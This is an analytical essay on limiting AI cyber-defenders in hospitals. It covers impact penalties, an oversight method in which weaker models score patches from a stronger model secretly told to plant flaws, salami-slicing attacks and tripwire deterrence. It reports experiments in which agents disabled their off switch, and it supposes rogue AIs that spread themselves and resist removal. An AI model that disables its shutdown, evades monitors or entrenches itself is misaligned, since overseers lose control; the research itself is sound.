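The defender's limit is the most the AI may do without asking anyone. The escalation threshold is the least harm that would lead people to use an option reserved for them. An attack gets no adequate response if the defender can't stop it within its limit and its harm is below the escalation threshold.

Suppose the hospitals' defenders can stop attacks that would do up to 2 million dollars of damage, and cutting off the region would cost 40 million. By Gruetzemacher's rule of proportion, the authority should not cut off the region to stop an attack that would do much less damage than that. An attack that would do 20 million of damage falls in the gap. The defenders can't stop it, so p, its chance of success, is high. The authority won't respond, so q is close to zero, and so is q × C, even if the threatened punishment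 is enormous.

Real attacks won't divide this neatly, because the defender's limit applies to the size of its own actions and the escalation threshold applies to the harm an attack does. Patching the right flaw early enough can stop a huge attack with a tiny action, while a fairly minor attack through a shared supplier may need a drastic one. Attackers who want to stay in the gap will therefore look for attacks that need a large response relative to the damage they do.

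### Setting the defender's limit

The simplest way to limit an AI defender is to list the actions it may take, such as isolating a machine or revoking a password. The list is easy to check, but the same action can have very different effects depending on its target. Isolating a receptionist's computer is a nuisance, while isolating the server that stores patients' allergies could kill someone. Researchers have therefore tried to define impact in general, so that designers don't have to foresee each case.

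Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI the goal of maximising

U = u − μR.

Here u measures how well the AI does its task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ is the weight on that penalty. u has an upper bound but R does not, so the AI can't make up for great disruption by doing its task extremely well. To calculate R, the AI compares the world in which it is running with one where nobody ever managed to switch it on. Every action moves some atoms, so the comparison covers only broad features of the world, perhaps billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In one version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these features.

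Another approach starts from the idea that harmful actions tend to close off possibilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability R(x; y) as a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more quickly an agent can get from situation x to situation y. The agent's penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline, usually what would have happened if the agent had done nothing:

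d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0),

where the sum covers all N possible situations s. If the defender isolates a server that a technician can reconnect, it closes off almost nothing. If it wipes the hospital's only backup, it closes off every situation in which the hospital still has its records. Simply asking whether the agent can get back to the baseline doesn't work as well, because an agent then pays the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

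Attainable utility preservation replaces situations with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let Q_i(a) be how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a, and Q_i(∅) how well it could do so after doing nothing. Then

penalty(a) = Σ |Q_i(a) − Q_i(∅)|,

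scale = Σ Q_i(∅),

score(a) = task reward − λ × penalty(a) / scale.

The weight λ has the same role as μ above. The auxiliary goals don't have to be anything people want. Turner and colleagues chose them at random when they tested the method in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. Five random goals were enough to make the agent careful. The researchers take this as evidence that an action that damages one goal usually affects many others.

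### One server or a whole region

Suppose a thief is copying patient files, and the defender can isolate one server, cut off the region or do nothing. The defender has three auxiliary goals, which are delivering test results, routing ambulance calls and paying staff. The invented scores below show how well it could pursue each goal after each action. The scale is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, and λ is 0.67, the default in the gridworld experiments.

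| Action | Test results | Ambulance calls | Pay | Penalty ÷ scale | Task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate one server | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Cut off the region | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.46 |

Cutting off the region would stop the thief completely, but it has a penalty of 8 + 9 + 7 = 24. The defender therefore isolates the server, which stops only most of the copying.

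The defender will still take an action with a large penalty if the reward is high enough. If the thief had other routes, so that isolating the server earned only 0.1, that action's score would fall to 0.08 and the defender would cut off the region instead. Designers who want a firm limit need a rule, such as forbidding any action whose penalty is more than a tenth of the scale. Krakovna and colleagues consider fixed constraints too inflexible for general use, since an agent that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. That matters less here, because people can authorise exceptions. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the AI should ask its designer for feedback. In the hospitals, the defender could ask the national authority to approve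 any action over the limit.

Choosing the weight λ may also be harder than it looks in the example. There, the defender isolates the server for any λ between about 0.5 and 18, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the useful range may be very narrow. Designers might lower λ through a million settings at which the AI does nothing, then make it dangerous with the next step. In the gridworlds, it seemed possible to lower λ gradually until the agent became useful, but few things can go wrong in a gridworld.

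A limit on each defender also doesn't limit their combined impact. If the defenders at forty hospitals each isolate ten machines, each has stayed within its limit, but all forty hospitals may have to close. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but call this a patch. The national authority could instead cap the total number of machines that defenders may isolate at once, although an attacker could then try to use up the quota.

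### When stopping an attack counts as high impact

These measures can discourage a defender from preventing a disaster. If the baseline is what happens when the AI does nothing, and that is a disaster, then preventing it changes the world a great deal. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the planet is a high-impact action.

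The same thing can happen in the hospitals. Suppose an intruder is about to wipe their systems, and the defender can stop this by patching one flaw. If the defender does nothing, each goal now scores 1, so the scale is 3.

| Action | Test results | Ambulance calls | Pay | Penalty ÷ scale | Task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the flaw | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.00 | 1.0 | −5.03 |
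| Cut off the region | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The patch is harmless and works perfectly, but it gets the worst score. The defender cuts off the region instead, because the result looks more like the disaster. The small scale exaggerates the difference, but the order is the same if the scale is kept at 30, where the patch scores 0.40 and the cut scores 0.93.

This calculation assumes that the defender has only one chance to act. Attainable utility preservation compares acting with doing nothing for a single step. If the defender could still patch the flaw a moment later, waiting one step would change little, so the penalty for patching now would be small. But comparing single steps misses delayed effects, so the more careful versions also simulate what happens if the agent keeps doing nothing. The penalty for patching then reflects the whole disaster that the patch prevents. The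 problem is therefore worst in fast attacks and in careful designs, but it isn't inevitable. In one gridworld test, an agent tasked with rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt did so despite the penalty, probably because one vase made little difference to its other goals.

One remedy is to penalise only decreases in what can be achieved, as relative reachability does. The patch then incurs no penalty, but in this attack neither does cutting off the region, because every goal stays at least as achievable as it would be after the disaster. The defender may therefore do anything that is no worse than the attack. This is close to Gruetzemacher's rule for human officials, except that the AI applies it. An attacker who could make a small intrusion look like a catastrophe could get the defender to cut off the region.

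There is also a safety reason to penalise increases. A defender that expects people to switch it off can pursue its goals much better if it prevents them from doing so, and a measure that counts only decreases does not penalise this. In both sets of experiments, agents that used such measures disabled their off switch. Agents that used the full version of attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in both directions, did not.

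Another option is to change the baseline so that the defender compares the world with how it was before the attack. Stopping the attack then keeps things as they were and incurs little impact penalty. But an agent with this baseline resists other changes too. Krakovna and colleagues put an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant, and it took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. A hospital defender might similarly block the staff from replacing an old computer system. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) defines interference as departing from the default course for some purpose other than the agent's task. By that definition, the defender interferes when it blocks the staff but not when it blocks an intruder, but it would have to be able to tell the two apart.

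| Measure | Does preventing a disaster count as high impact? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from a world where the AI was never switched on | Yes | Would not deflect the asteroid |
| Attainable utility, changes in both directions | Yes, if doing nothing lets the disaster happen | May prefer a worse rescue that looks more like the disaster |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, decreases only | Mostly no | May disable the off switch |
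| Difference from the starting state | No | Resists legitimate changes |

Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted can also make the agent undo its own work. In the vase experiments, some agents took the vase off the belt, collected their reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it would break. A defender with this fault might throw out an intruder and then let them back in. Comparing instead with a world in which the agent skipped only its latest action removes this incentive.

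Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is a poor baseline for tasks that need continuous control, such as motorway driving. Experts could write a safe default policy instead, but Lindner and colleagues regard designing one as an open problem. A reasonable default for a hospital might be to keep the last configuration an administrator approved. This would allow upgrades and keep the AI's impact penalty for stopping an attack low, unless the intruder has stolen an administrator's account.

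Another way around the problem is to exempt the AI's messages from the penalty, so that the defender can stay low-impact and still tell people what to do. Armstrong and Levinstein describe such an exemption and warn that it does not make the message itself safe. Naiff and Goel (2023) similarly note in *Low-impact agency* that an agent could get around an impact measure by convincing a person to act for it. A faulty defender could therefore do great harm through its requests, so officials would have to check them independently.

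### A limit that adjusts itself

In May 2026, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published a version of attainable utility preservation that adjusts its own weight. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score each possible action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. After each decision, the system updates the weight by the rule

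new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α),

where loss is the harm done, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm that people have chosen to tolerate, and η sets how quickly the weight changes. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and harmless decisions gradually make it less so.

They prove that after n decisions the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the baseline. For example, if λ* is 1.5, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 6/n. After 300 decisions, an agent with a 5% target would have an average loss of at most 7%. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces, but it assumes that the baseline action never causes harm.

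The main test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing only four random files from the project. With a 5% target for flawed patches, the system chose a flawed patch for 5.0% of the problems and solved 14.3% of them. Always choosing the least thorough patch, which was never flawed, solved 12.0%. Always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of those patches were flawed. The weak overseers kept the stronger model near the target, but the system solved only about half as many problems as it would have by always choosing the most thorough patch.

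The other test used text-based adventure games in which players can lie, steal and hurt people. In one game, an agent given a 10% target had a 10.9% rate of avoidable violations, compared with 21.5% for an unrestricted agent. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action with the fewest violations. That baseline would suit a network defender better than inaction, if somebody can judge during an attack which action is safest.

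The method could fail badly in the hospitals if inaction is the baseline. Doing nothing during an attack causes harm, which violates the guarantee's assumption that inaction is safe. If the system counts the attacker's damage as loss, each new loss also raises λ and pushes the defender further towards doing nothing. An attacker could then stop the defender from acting just by continuing to attack. Counting only avoidable harm, as in the games, would help.

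Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls the long-run rate of harm and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. With a 5% target, the guarantee allows 50 harmful actions in 1,000 decisions, and all 50 could happen on the same night. A patient attacker could also wait for months of harmless decisions to bring λ down. The method is a reasonable way to set a defender's limit for everyday intrusions, but the most drastic actions would still need a firm cap.

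### Attacks in slices

Even a well-chosen limit leaves some attacks that the defender can't stop, and an attacker can often divide one large attack into steps that are each too small for people to escalate over. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article by Richard Maass in the Texas National Security Review, traces the term "salami tactics" to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have got his rivals to cut off parts of their own party "like slices of salami". Thomas Schelling, a theorist of strategy, applied the idea to the Cold War, describing an intruder who starts "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then expands gradually, never presenting the sudden challenge that the other side has promised to meet.

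*Credible Commitments* describes how the Soviet Union could have taken West Berlin this way. After some border clashes, it sends a division to keep things calm. Then it closes the road to the city, claiming a right to control its own territory. As the city runs short of supplies, East Germany offers to provide them, while Soviet tanks keep everyone else out. At each step, Western governments must decide whether this is an invasion, and each time it is easier to say no.

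The tactic works because doing nothing can be reasonable at every step. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observes that many territories are not worth a war. Suppose an attacker does 3 million dollars of damage to the hospitals each week, and cutting off the region would cost 40 million. After 14 weeks the damage totals 42 million, but cutting off the region won't recover any of it. If the officials consider only the next week, they are still comparing a loss of 3 million with a cost of 40 million, as they were at the beginning.

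The officials should consider the whole campaign instead. A year of such attacks would cost 156 million. If cutting off the region had an even chance of ending them, it would save 78 million on average and would be worth doing in the first week. But in the first week they see only an ordinary burglary. The attacker's advantage comes from hiding how long the campaign will last.

Impact measures can fail in a similar way. If a defender compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, everything that has already happened becomes part of the baseline. The defender could then do a lot of damage through many steps that each look minor. Simulating the future helps with an action's delayed effects, but not with steps the defender hasn't planned yet.

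Maass finds that salami tactics appeal to states when retaliating would harm the victim, the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, each step is easy, and the attacker can calm fears about what it will do next. Most of this seems to apply to an intruder in the hospitals. Cutting off a region is harmful, and nobody can easily prove that every copy of an AI is gone. The defenders' limits make some steps easy, and an unidentified intruder has no reputation to worry about. But his article is about expansionist states, so applying it to software is an analogy.

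Gradual entrenchment is harder to deal with, because it may do no harm until it's too late. Suppose a rogue AI copies itself into one more water company every week and leaves the water running. In the first week, people could remove it by taking one company's computers offline for a day. By the thirtieth, they would have to do this to thirty companies at once, or the AI could spread back from any they missed. The response would be far more disruptive, but there would still be no visible harm. If officials escalate only when the harm justifies the disruption, their threshold for escalating rises every week.

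### Narrowing the gap

One remedy is to give people milder options. If the cheapest reserved option costs 40 million dollars, the gap runs from 2 million to 40 million. If officials could also suspend the supplier's access to one hospital for 3 million, or to all forty for 12 million, they could answer most of the attacks in between at a cost that roughly matches the harm. Regional or hospital staff could be authorized to order the mildest options, so that the national authority doesn't have to decide everything.

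This is probably the most useful remedy against criminals, because it makes a response believable without a catastrophe. But somebody has to be available to make all these decisions, and an attacker could flood them with small requests. Milder options may also fail against an AI that has already spread, if Gruetzemacher is right about the sudden jump in scale.

Cumulative accounting means adding up the harm from related incidents and responding to the total. It directly counters slicing, but attackers can adapt to the rule. If the authority acts when the damage over 13 weeks reaches 40 million, an attacker who does 3 million in damage a week can stay at 39 million indefinitely. The authority also has to know which incidents are related. If it treats unrelated burglaries as one campaign, it may cut off a region without good reason, and a terrorist group that wants the region cut off could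 add incidents until the total is high enough. To counter entrenchment, the authority would have to count access as well as harm, for example how many water companies an intruder could shut down at once.

The authority also has to decide whether to publish its threshold. Publishing it makes it harder for officials to back down after a large attack, but lets attackers see how much damage they can do without triggering a response. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, an attacker who kept the damage just below the $100 million trigger and killed nobody might avoid the power, unless another trigger applied.

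An ambiguous threshold makes that calculation riskier. Suppose attackers gain as much as they destroy, succeed 90% of the time and would lose 50 million if the authority responded. If they know that it acts only at 40 million, they can safely do 39 million of damage. If they think that the threshold could be anywhere between 10 and 40 million, with every figure equally likely, an attack that does x million of damage is worthwhile only while

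0.9x > 50 × (x − 10)/30,

which is when x is below about 22. Keeping the threshold vague has deterred almost half of the range that was previously safe. It has done nothing about slices of 3 million, which are below any threshold the attacker thinks possible.

The threshold also becomes less ambiguous as attackers see which attacks go unanswered. If the authority ignores an attack that does 20 million of damage, attackers learn that the threshold is probably higher. They may also guess correctly from the start that officials will be lenient. Athenarium, a blog that discusses Schelling's work, recounts his example of the Berlin Wall. The West had committed itself to Berlin, but it was unclear whether this obliged it to oppose the Wall by force, and the Soviets probably expected that the West would not do so.

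The authority could publish a level of harm at which it will certainly act and keep its discretion below that. This would be better than complete secrecy, because officials who have promised nothing can always find a reason to wait. The defenders' limit will be harder to keep vague, because an attacker who steals a copy of the software can test it thousands of times in private and find out exactly what it will and won't do.

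## Do small forces that trigger a larger response deter attack?

The Western garrison in Cold War Berlin was known to be weak, but Thomas Schelling argued that it kept the Soviet army out because an attack on it would start a larger war. If software can work the same way, the hospitals' AI defenders might deter attackers they cannot stop.

### The Berlin garrison

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the Western allies kept at most 12,000 soldiers there. Soviet forces could have overrun them. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that these soldiers could still deter an attack because their deaths would trigger a larger response.

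The Soviet army could not take Berlin without killing many of the American troops stationed there. An American president who had been reluctant to fight for the city would then have to choose between going to war and giving it up after thousands of Americans had died there. Schelling expected pride, honour and reputation to rule out giving it up. Soviet leaders could foresee this, so they would treat an attack on the garrison as the start of a war with the United States. The city was also so small that the allies could not overlook minor losses of ground, which made it hard to seize a little at a time.

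A tripwire force like this one barely changes p, the attacker's chance of taking the city. It is meant to raise q, the attacker's estimate of the chance of a larger response. A treaty is meant to do that too, but a government can reinterpret a treaty, as France did when it abandoned Czechoslovakia in 1938. A government would struggle to justify not responding after thousands of its soldiers had been killed.

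### Berlin, Korea and Belgium

Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, reject Schelling's account. Drawing on Soviet archives opened since he wrote, they argue that Moscow never intended to invade West Berlin, even in the crises of 1948–49 and 1958–61, so the garrison can't have prevented an invasion. Schelling's supporters could reply that the garrison made an invasion too unattractive to plan. But in the summer of 1961, communist officials were discussing how to stop refugees from leaving East Germany and how the West would react to a closed border, and an invasion of West Berlin doesn't seem to have come up. Berlin is therefore weak evidence for tripwires, though it doesn't show that they fail.

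Poast and Reiter also doubt that soldiers' deaths would make a government fight. The United States lost soldiers in Lebanon in the early 1980s and in Somalia in the early 1990s, and both times it withdrew. In 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers within a few weeks and killed 126 Americans, but Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Attackers may also expect a democracy to back down when it won't. Poast and Reiter think Japan made this mistake in 1941, Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990. The Americans or the British fought in each case, but the prospect of war with them had not deterred the attack.

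Their other objection is that an attacker may try for a fait accompli. Even if it expects a response, it may hope to win before reinforcements arrive, and then to be so well established that no one thinks a counterattack is worthwhile.

Their main example is Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American soldiers were there. Kim said up to 20,000, and estimated the South Korean army at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September, North Korean officials thought that no more than 2,400 Americans remained. In April 1950, Stalin approved the invasion after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. When Stalin heard of the first American casualties, he urged Kim to hurry.

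Stalin seems to have cared more about whether American troops could slow the advance than about whether their deaths would anger anyone. But other things had changed between his two decisions. He had come to see political advantages in a war, including a chance to stop China from rivalling him as leader of the communist world. The American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, had also given a speech in January 1950 describing a defensive perimeter that appeared to leave out South Korea. The speech probably mattered less than people once thought, because Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed it as a smokescreen and Stalin went on worrying about American intervention.

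Their 1914 case is hypothetical and involves British troops stationed at Liège, a Belgian fortress city. Germany planned to defeat France by marching through Belgium before Russia was ready to fight. The Belgian chief of staff thought Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000, and it fell two days later than Germany had planned. The German generals had assumed that Britain would join the war, but too late to save Belgium or France. They would have learned nothing new from a few British deaths at Liège, but a large British force there might have ruined their timetable. Nobody can check what Germany would have done if it had faced such a force. Still, the German plans are good evidence that an attacker can be almost certain of a response and attack anyway.

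Poast and Reiter conclude that troops abroad deter when they shift the local balance of power, either by stopping an attack or by slowing it. Governments themselves may be wary of tripwires. In the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders recognised that soldiers' deaths might drag them into an unwanted war, and took steps to make such deaths less likely. Officials who feared escalation could do something similar with software, for example by setting a defender to shut down when it meets a serious attack.

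### When a tripwire might work

*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack, 2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, defends tripwires under two conditions. The defending state must have a strong sense of nationhood, which Slack thinks every modern state has, and an attack must involve one country's soldiers openly killing another's. People who never met the victims then feel that someone has attacked their nation, so they demand a response and turn on leaders who back down. Leaders elsewhere face similar publics, even in dictatorships, so they can see the danger without knowing much about the defending state's politics.

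The defending state must also have what Slack calls the capacity to escalate, meaning that it can send enough troops after the fighting starts to stop the attacker from keeping what it has taken. The troops don't have to arrive at once, because an attacker gains little from seizing territory that it expects to lose. Poast and Reiter disagree, because they think a quick gain can discourage the defending state from fighting back at all. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the attacker expects to keep its gain, and for how long.

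Korea in 1950 may not be a counterexample to Slack's theory, even though the United States was able to send an army and did. Slack defines a tripwire as a small combat force, and North Korean officials described the remaining Americans as instructors, so Stalin may not have seen them as a tripwire.

Slack's cases are Chad, Cyprus and Taiwan. France sent troops to Chad in 1978 and withdrew them in 1980, and Libya prevailed there over the next two years. French troops returned in 1983 to hold what Slack calls a "red line in the desert", so he can compare Libya's actions with and without them in its way. Greek forces on Cyprus failed to deter Turkey in 1974 because Greece could not send enough reinforcements. In the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, the American tripwire consisted of ships and aircraft, which can move away from danger more easily than a garrison. Slack chose these cases to develop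 his theory, so they are not an independent test of it.

He also accepts that a tripwire deters only open war. A determined attacker will look for methods that don't set it off, which would include most cyberattacks.

### Do attacks on soldiers make people want to fight?

Slack's mechanism depends on how the public reacts, and Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward have tested that reaction among Americans. In the two experiments in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad increased support for escalation only modestly. The responses looked more like a desire for revenge than concern for the country's reputation. For *The tripwire effect* (2023), they used short invented stories, called vignettes, and conjoint experiments, which vary several details of a scenario at once to see which ones change people's answers. They concluded that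 the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

*How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), an article on the American political website HotAir, gives figures from a related experiment. Respondents read about an attack on another country and said whether they would support American intervention.

| What respondents read | Change in support for intervention |
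|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of American troops are in the country, rather than none | about +3 points |
| A few thousand American troops are there, rather than none | about +3 points |
| The country has an alliance treaty with the United States | about +5 points |
| The UN Security Council approves of intervention | about +5 points |
| The odds of success are roughly even, rather than almost certain | about −6 points |
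| The operation will probably fail, rather than almost certainly succeed | about −15 points |

A few thousand soldiers had as much effect as tens of thousands, as Schelling would expect if soldiers matter as symbols. But the effect was small, and the prospect of failure had an effect about five times as large. The experiment varied whether troops were present, not whether they died, so it may understate how people would react to a massacre.

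Survey respondents considering a hypothetical war also haven't seen funerals for real soldiers. Slack cites survey research by Michael Tomz in which respondents judged a leader more harshly for backing down after 20 deaths. Slack concedes that this isn't a close match for a tripwire, because the deaths in Tomz's scenario came after the leader had sent in the military, whereas tripwire deaths come before the larger military response.

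An authority may struggle to win public support for drastic measures that seem unlikely to succeed. People who might accept a day without the internet to remove an intruder may refuse if engineers tell them the intruder will probably survive. An attacker that has made itself hard to remove has therefore also made the public less likely to support an attempt.

### What worked in past crises

Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work*, examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, known as extended deterrence. Deterrence succeeded more often when the local military balance favoured the defending state, and when that state had close economic and political ties with the state it was protecting. Alliances, nuclear weapons, overall military strength and firmness in earlier crises made no systematic difference.

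Once deterrence had failed, defending states were more likely to fight for an ally or for a country of military value. Taken at face value, this means alliance treaties made a response more likely without deterring attackers.

Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, extended the work to 58 cases. He found that deterrence was stronger when the defending state could prevent a quick and decisive victory. This supports Poast and Reiter's view that troops deter by obstructing an attack.

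Other scholars have disputed these results. According to Fearon (2002), Huth and Russett counted deterrence as successful in 34 of the 58 crises, while Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein thought that only 10 of the cases belonged in such a study. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, built a new statistical model from Huth and Russett's reasoning and found that alliances and nuclear weapons did influence attackers' and defenders' decisions. The balance of forces also mattered in their results, so its influence is the safest finding to rely on.

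Deterrence is hard to measure partly because a success is an attack that didn't happen. Huth and Russett had to judge whether each attacker held back because of the threat, and the Berlin archives show how easily such judgements can go wrong. Huth and Russett also left out Korea in 1950, because the United States had not openly threatened to defend the South before the invasion. If they were right, then Korea, Poast and Reiter's best example, is a case of troops without a public promise of defence. The hospitals' defenders would have such a promise behind them if the national authority made one.

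### A destroyed defender leaves no dead soldiers

Berlin's garrison was hard to avoid because an army cannot enter a city unnoticed. But an intruder in a hospital's network may get past the AI defender without disabling it, by feeding it false logs or entering through the scheduling supplier. An alarm that sounds only when someone disables the defender would miss such intruders, so a tripwire for hospitals would have to protect whatever attackers want, such as patient records, backups and the controls of medical equipment.

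Soldiers' deaths are also public and hard to mistake for an accident, but a defender could stop working because of an attack, a power failure or a faulty update. Engineers could make each defender send a regular signal and treat a missed signal as an alarm. But if forty hospitals have one defender each, and each defender fails once a month for ordinary reasons, the authority will receive 480 false alarms a year and officials will learn to ignore them. Officials could respond only when many defenders fail together, but a single bad update can also disable every copy of the same software at once.

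*Cyberattacks and public opinion* reports an experiment in which 2,025 American respondents were less willing to support retaliation when they were less certain who the attacker was. They gave friendly countries more benefit of the doubt than rivals. If an AI system had no owner, or none that anyone could identify, it would be even harder to tell who was responsible.

Sometimes officials know who the attacker is, but the attacker denies it. In survey experiments with American military cadets, Sukin and Hedgecock's *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026) found that cadets were more likely to favour escalation after a deniable attack, such as one carried out by hackers or a proxy group, but chose milder responses. A mild response might be enough to discourage a small theft, but it would undermine a tripwire, which depends on the attacker expecting to face something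 much larger than the force it has just destroyed.

Even an obvious and admitted attack on a defender might not anger anyone, because a technician can restore the software from a backup, perhaps within the hour. Such a quick recovery is very useful to the hospital, but it leaves officials with no loss that would justify a drastic response. Something other than the defender's destruction would have to commit them to one.

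### What else could commit people to respond?

The patients could play the same role as the soldiers, because they are citizens of the country whose officials must decide, and their deaths might anger people more than the deaths of soldiers abroad. Leal and Musgrave report in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023) that Americans generally favour answering a cyberattack in kind, but accept harsher responses as the economic damage and the number of deaths grow. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes studies in which cyberattacks made people angry, and the anger led them to demand vengeance. The attacks also made people afraid and less confident that the authorities could protect them.

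Attackers can avoid much of this anger by not killing anyone. *Responding to Uncertainty* summarises research showing that people are less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. The 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which intruders entered American government networks through a shared software supplier, resembles the attack on the forty hospitals. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that 42% of Americans wanted offensive retaliation for the hack. More than two thirds wanted retaliation when asked to imagine a Russian-backed group stealing large amounts of personal data in person.

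Anger may also favour the wrong response. If Musgrave and Ward are right that people want revenge more than they want to protect a reputation, the public would probably support seizing a gang's servers or striking back at a foreign intelligence service, but might not support cutting off the region where the victims live. Taking revenge on a rogue AI could be harder still, since there may be nobody to arrest and no country to strike.

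The most drastic options may also be less credible. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* models deterrence between nuclear powers mathematically, and in its model a greater risk of catastrophe makes war worse for both sides. This helps to frighten the attacker, but it can also make the defending state less willing to fight. By analogy, an authority that threatens to shut down much of the internet may frighten a gang less than one that threatens to suspend a single supplier, because the gang may not believe the larger threat.

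A treaty could commit the authority to protect hospitals in an allied country. If Huth and Russett are right, the treaty would make a response more likely but do little to discourage attackers. Signorino and Tarar's results are more encouraging about deterrence. In either case, the treaty would need to define what counts as an attack on a defender, or the allies could dismiss an attack as a technical fault.

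Within a single country, a law could serve a similar purpose. The AI Kill Switch Act would permit officials to order a shutdown but, as described, would not require one. A stricter law could require them to respond when an attack disables a certain number of defenders. Breaking such a law would have worse consequences for a government than breaking a promise made in a speech. But officials would still decide whether the conditions had been met, and a reluctant government could keep investigating until the crisis was over.

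An automatic rule would close this loophole, such as a program that cuts the supplier's connections nationwide as soon as 20 defenders fail at once. Attackers would have little reason to doubt the threat, because it wouldn't depend on anyone's anger or courage. But the rule would take the decision away from people, which the arrangement was meant to prevent. It would also let anyone who wanted the outage cause it by disabling 20 defenders. The Berlin garrison avoided both problems, because the soldiers' deaths would have put great pressure on the president without making the decision for him.

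A weaker rule might preserve some of that pressure. It could require the authority to announce any attack that disables several defenders, and to say publicly within a day what it will do. Officials would still decide how to respond, but they couldn't quietly ignore the attack. No study has tested whether this would commit them to anything, and publicly announcing a false alarm could be embarrassing.

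None of these commitments would help if the authority couldn't undo what the attacker had done. Under Slack's theory, the defenders would be like the Greek forces on Cyprus, whose reinforcements could not arrive in sufficient numbers. This problem is serious against an AI that has already copied itself around the world, since Vermeer doubts that even the most drastic options would reliably remove it. It is smaller against a gang or a foreign state, whose servers officials may be able to find and seize.

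### Defenders that can do more than die

Comparing an AI defender to a tripwire understates what it can do alone. A hospital's defender stops many intruders by itself, whereas the Berlin garrison could not have held the city. Against a thief with a stolen password, the defender is more like the 20,000 American soldiers in Korea in 1949, who made a quick victory unlikely. This is deterrence by denial, which doesn't depend on anyone getting angry or on the attacker understanding human politics.

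In the earlier ransomware example, the gang would be deterred only if it thought the chance of a response was above 18% without an AI defender, or above 6% with one. Suppose the gang puts that chance at 10%. A tripwire that raised it by three points, to 13%, would not deter the gang, but a defender that blocked most attacks would, even with the chance still at 10%. The three points are an illustrative figure from the survey, and public support is not the same as the chance that officials will act.

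A defender can also help by slowing an attack that it can't stop. Suppose an intruder needs one hour to encrypt a hospital's records, and the authority needs four hours to order the supplier's connections cut. If the defender keeps isolating infected machines and revoking stolen passwords, the intruder may have to break in repeatedly and could take six hours to finish. Together, these small actions give people time to cut the connections before the intruder finishes. If Huth's finding about quick victories applies to software at all, it suggests that attackers would take this delay into account before attacking.

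Poast and Reiter would strengthen a weak garrison by sending more troops. Installing more copies of an AI defender is cheaper and doesn't require giving any copy greater powers. Putting defenders at the scheduling supplier and at the smaller clinics that share its software would leave an intruder fewer places to start. But extra copies don't help when the only effective response is one they must leave to people. If the intruder already controls the supplier, and only a nationwide disconnection would remove the intruder, the hospitals are as exposed as South Korea was in the spring of 1950, however many defenders they have.

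## When would a threat held by people deter an AI attacker?

If a nationwide disconnection is the only way to remove an intruder from the hospitals, the hospitals depend on the threat that people will order one to deter the attacker. That threat has to outweigh whatever the attacker expects to gain. It also has to deter an AI system, which may not have a government's or a gang's reasons for caution.

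### An illustrative model

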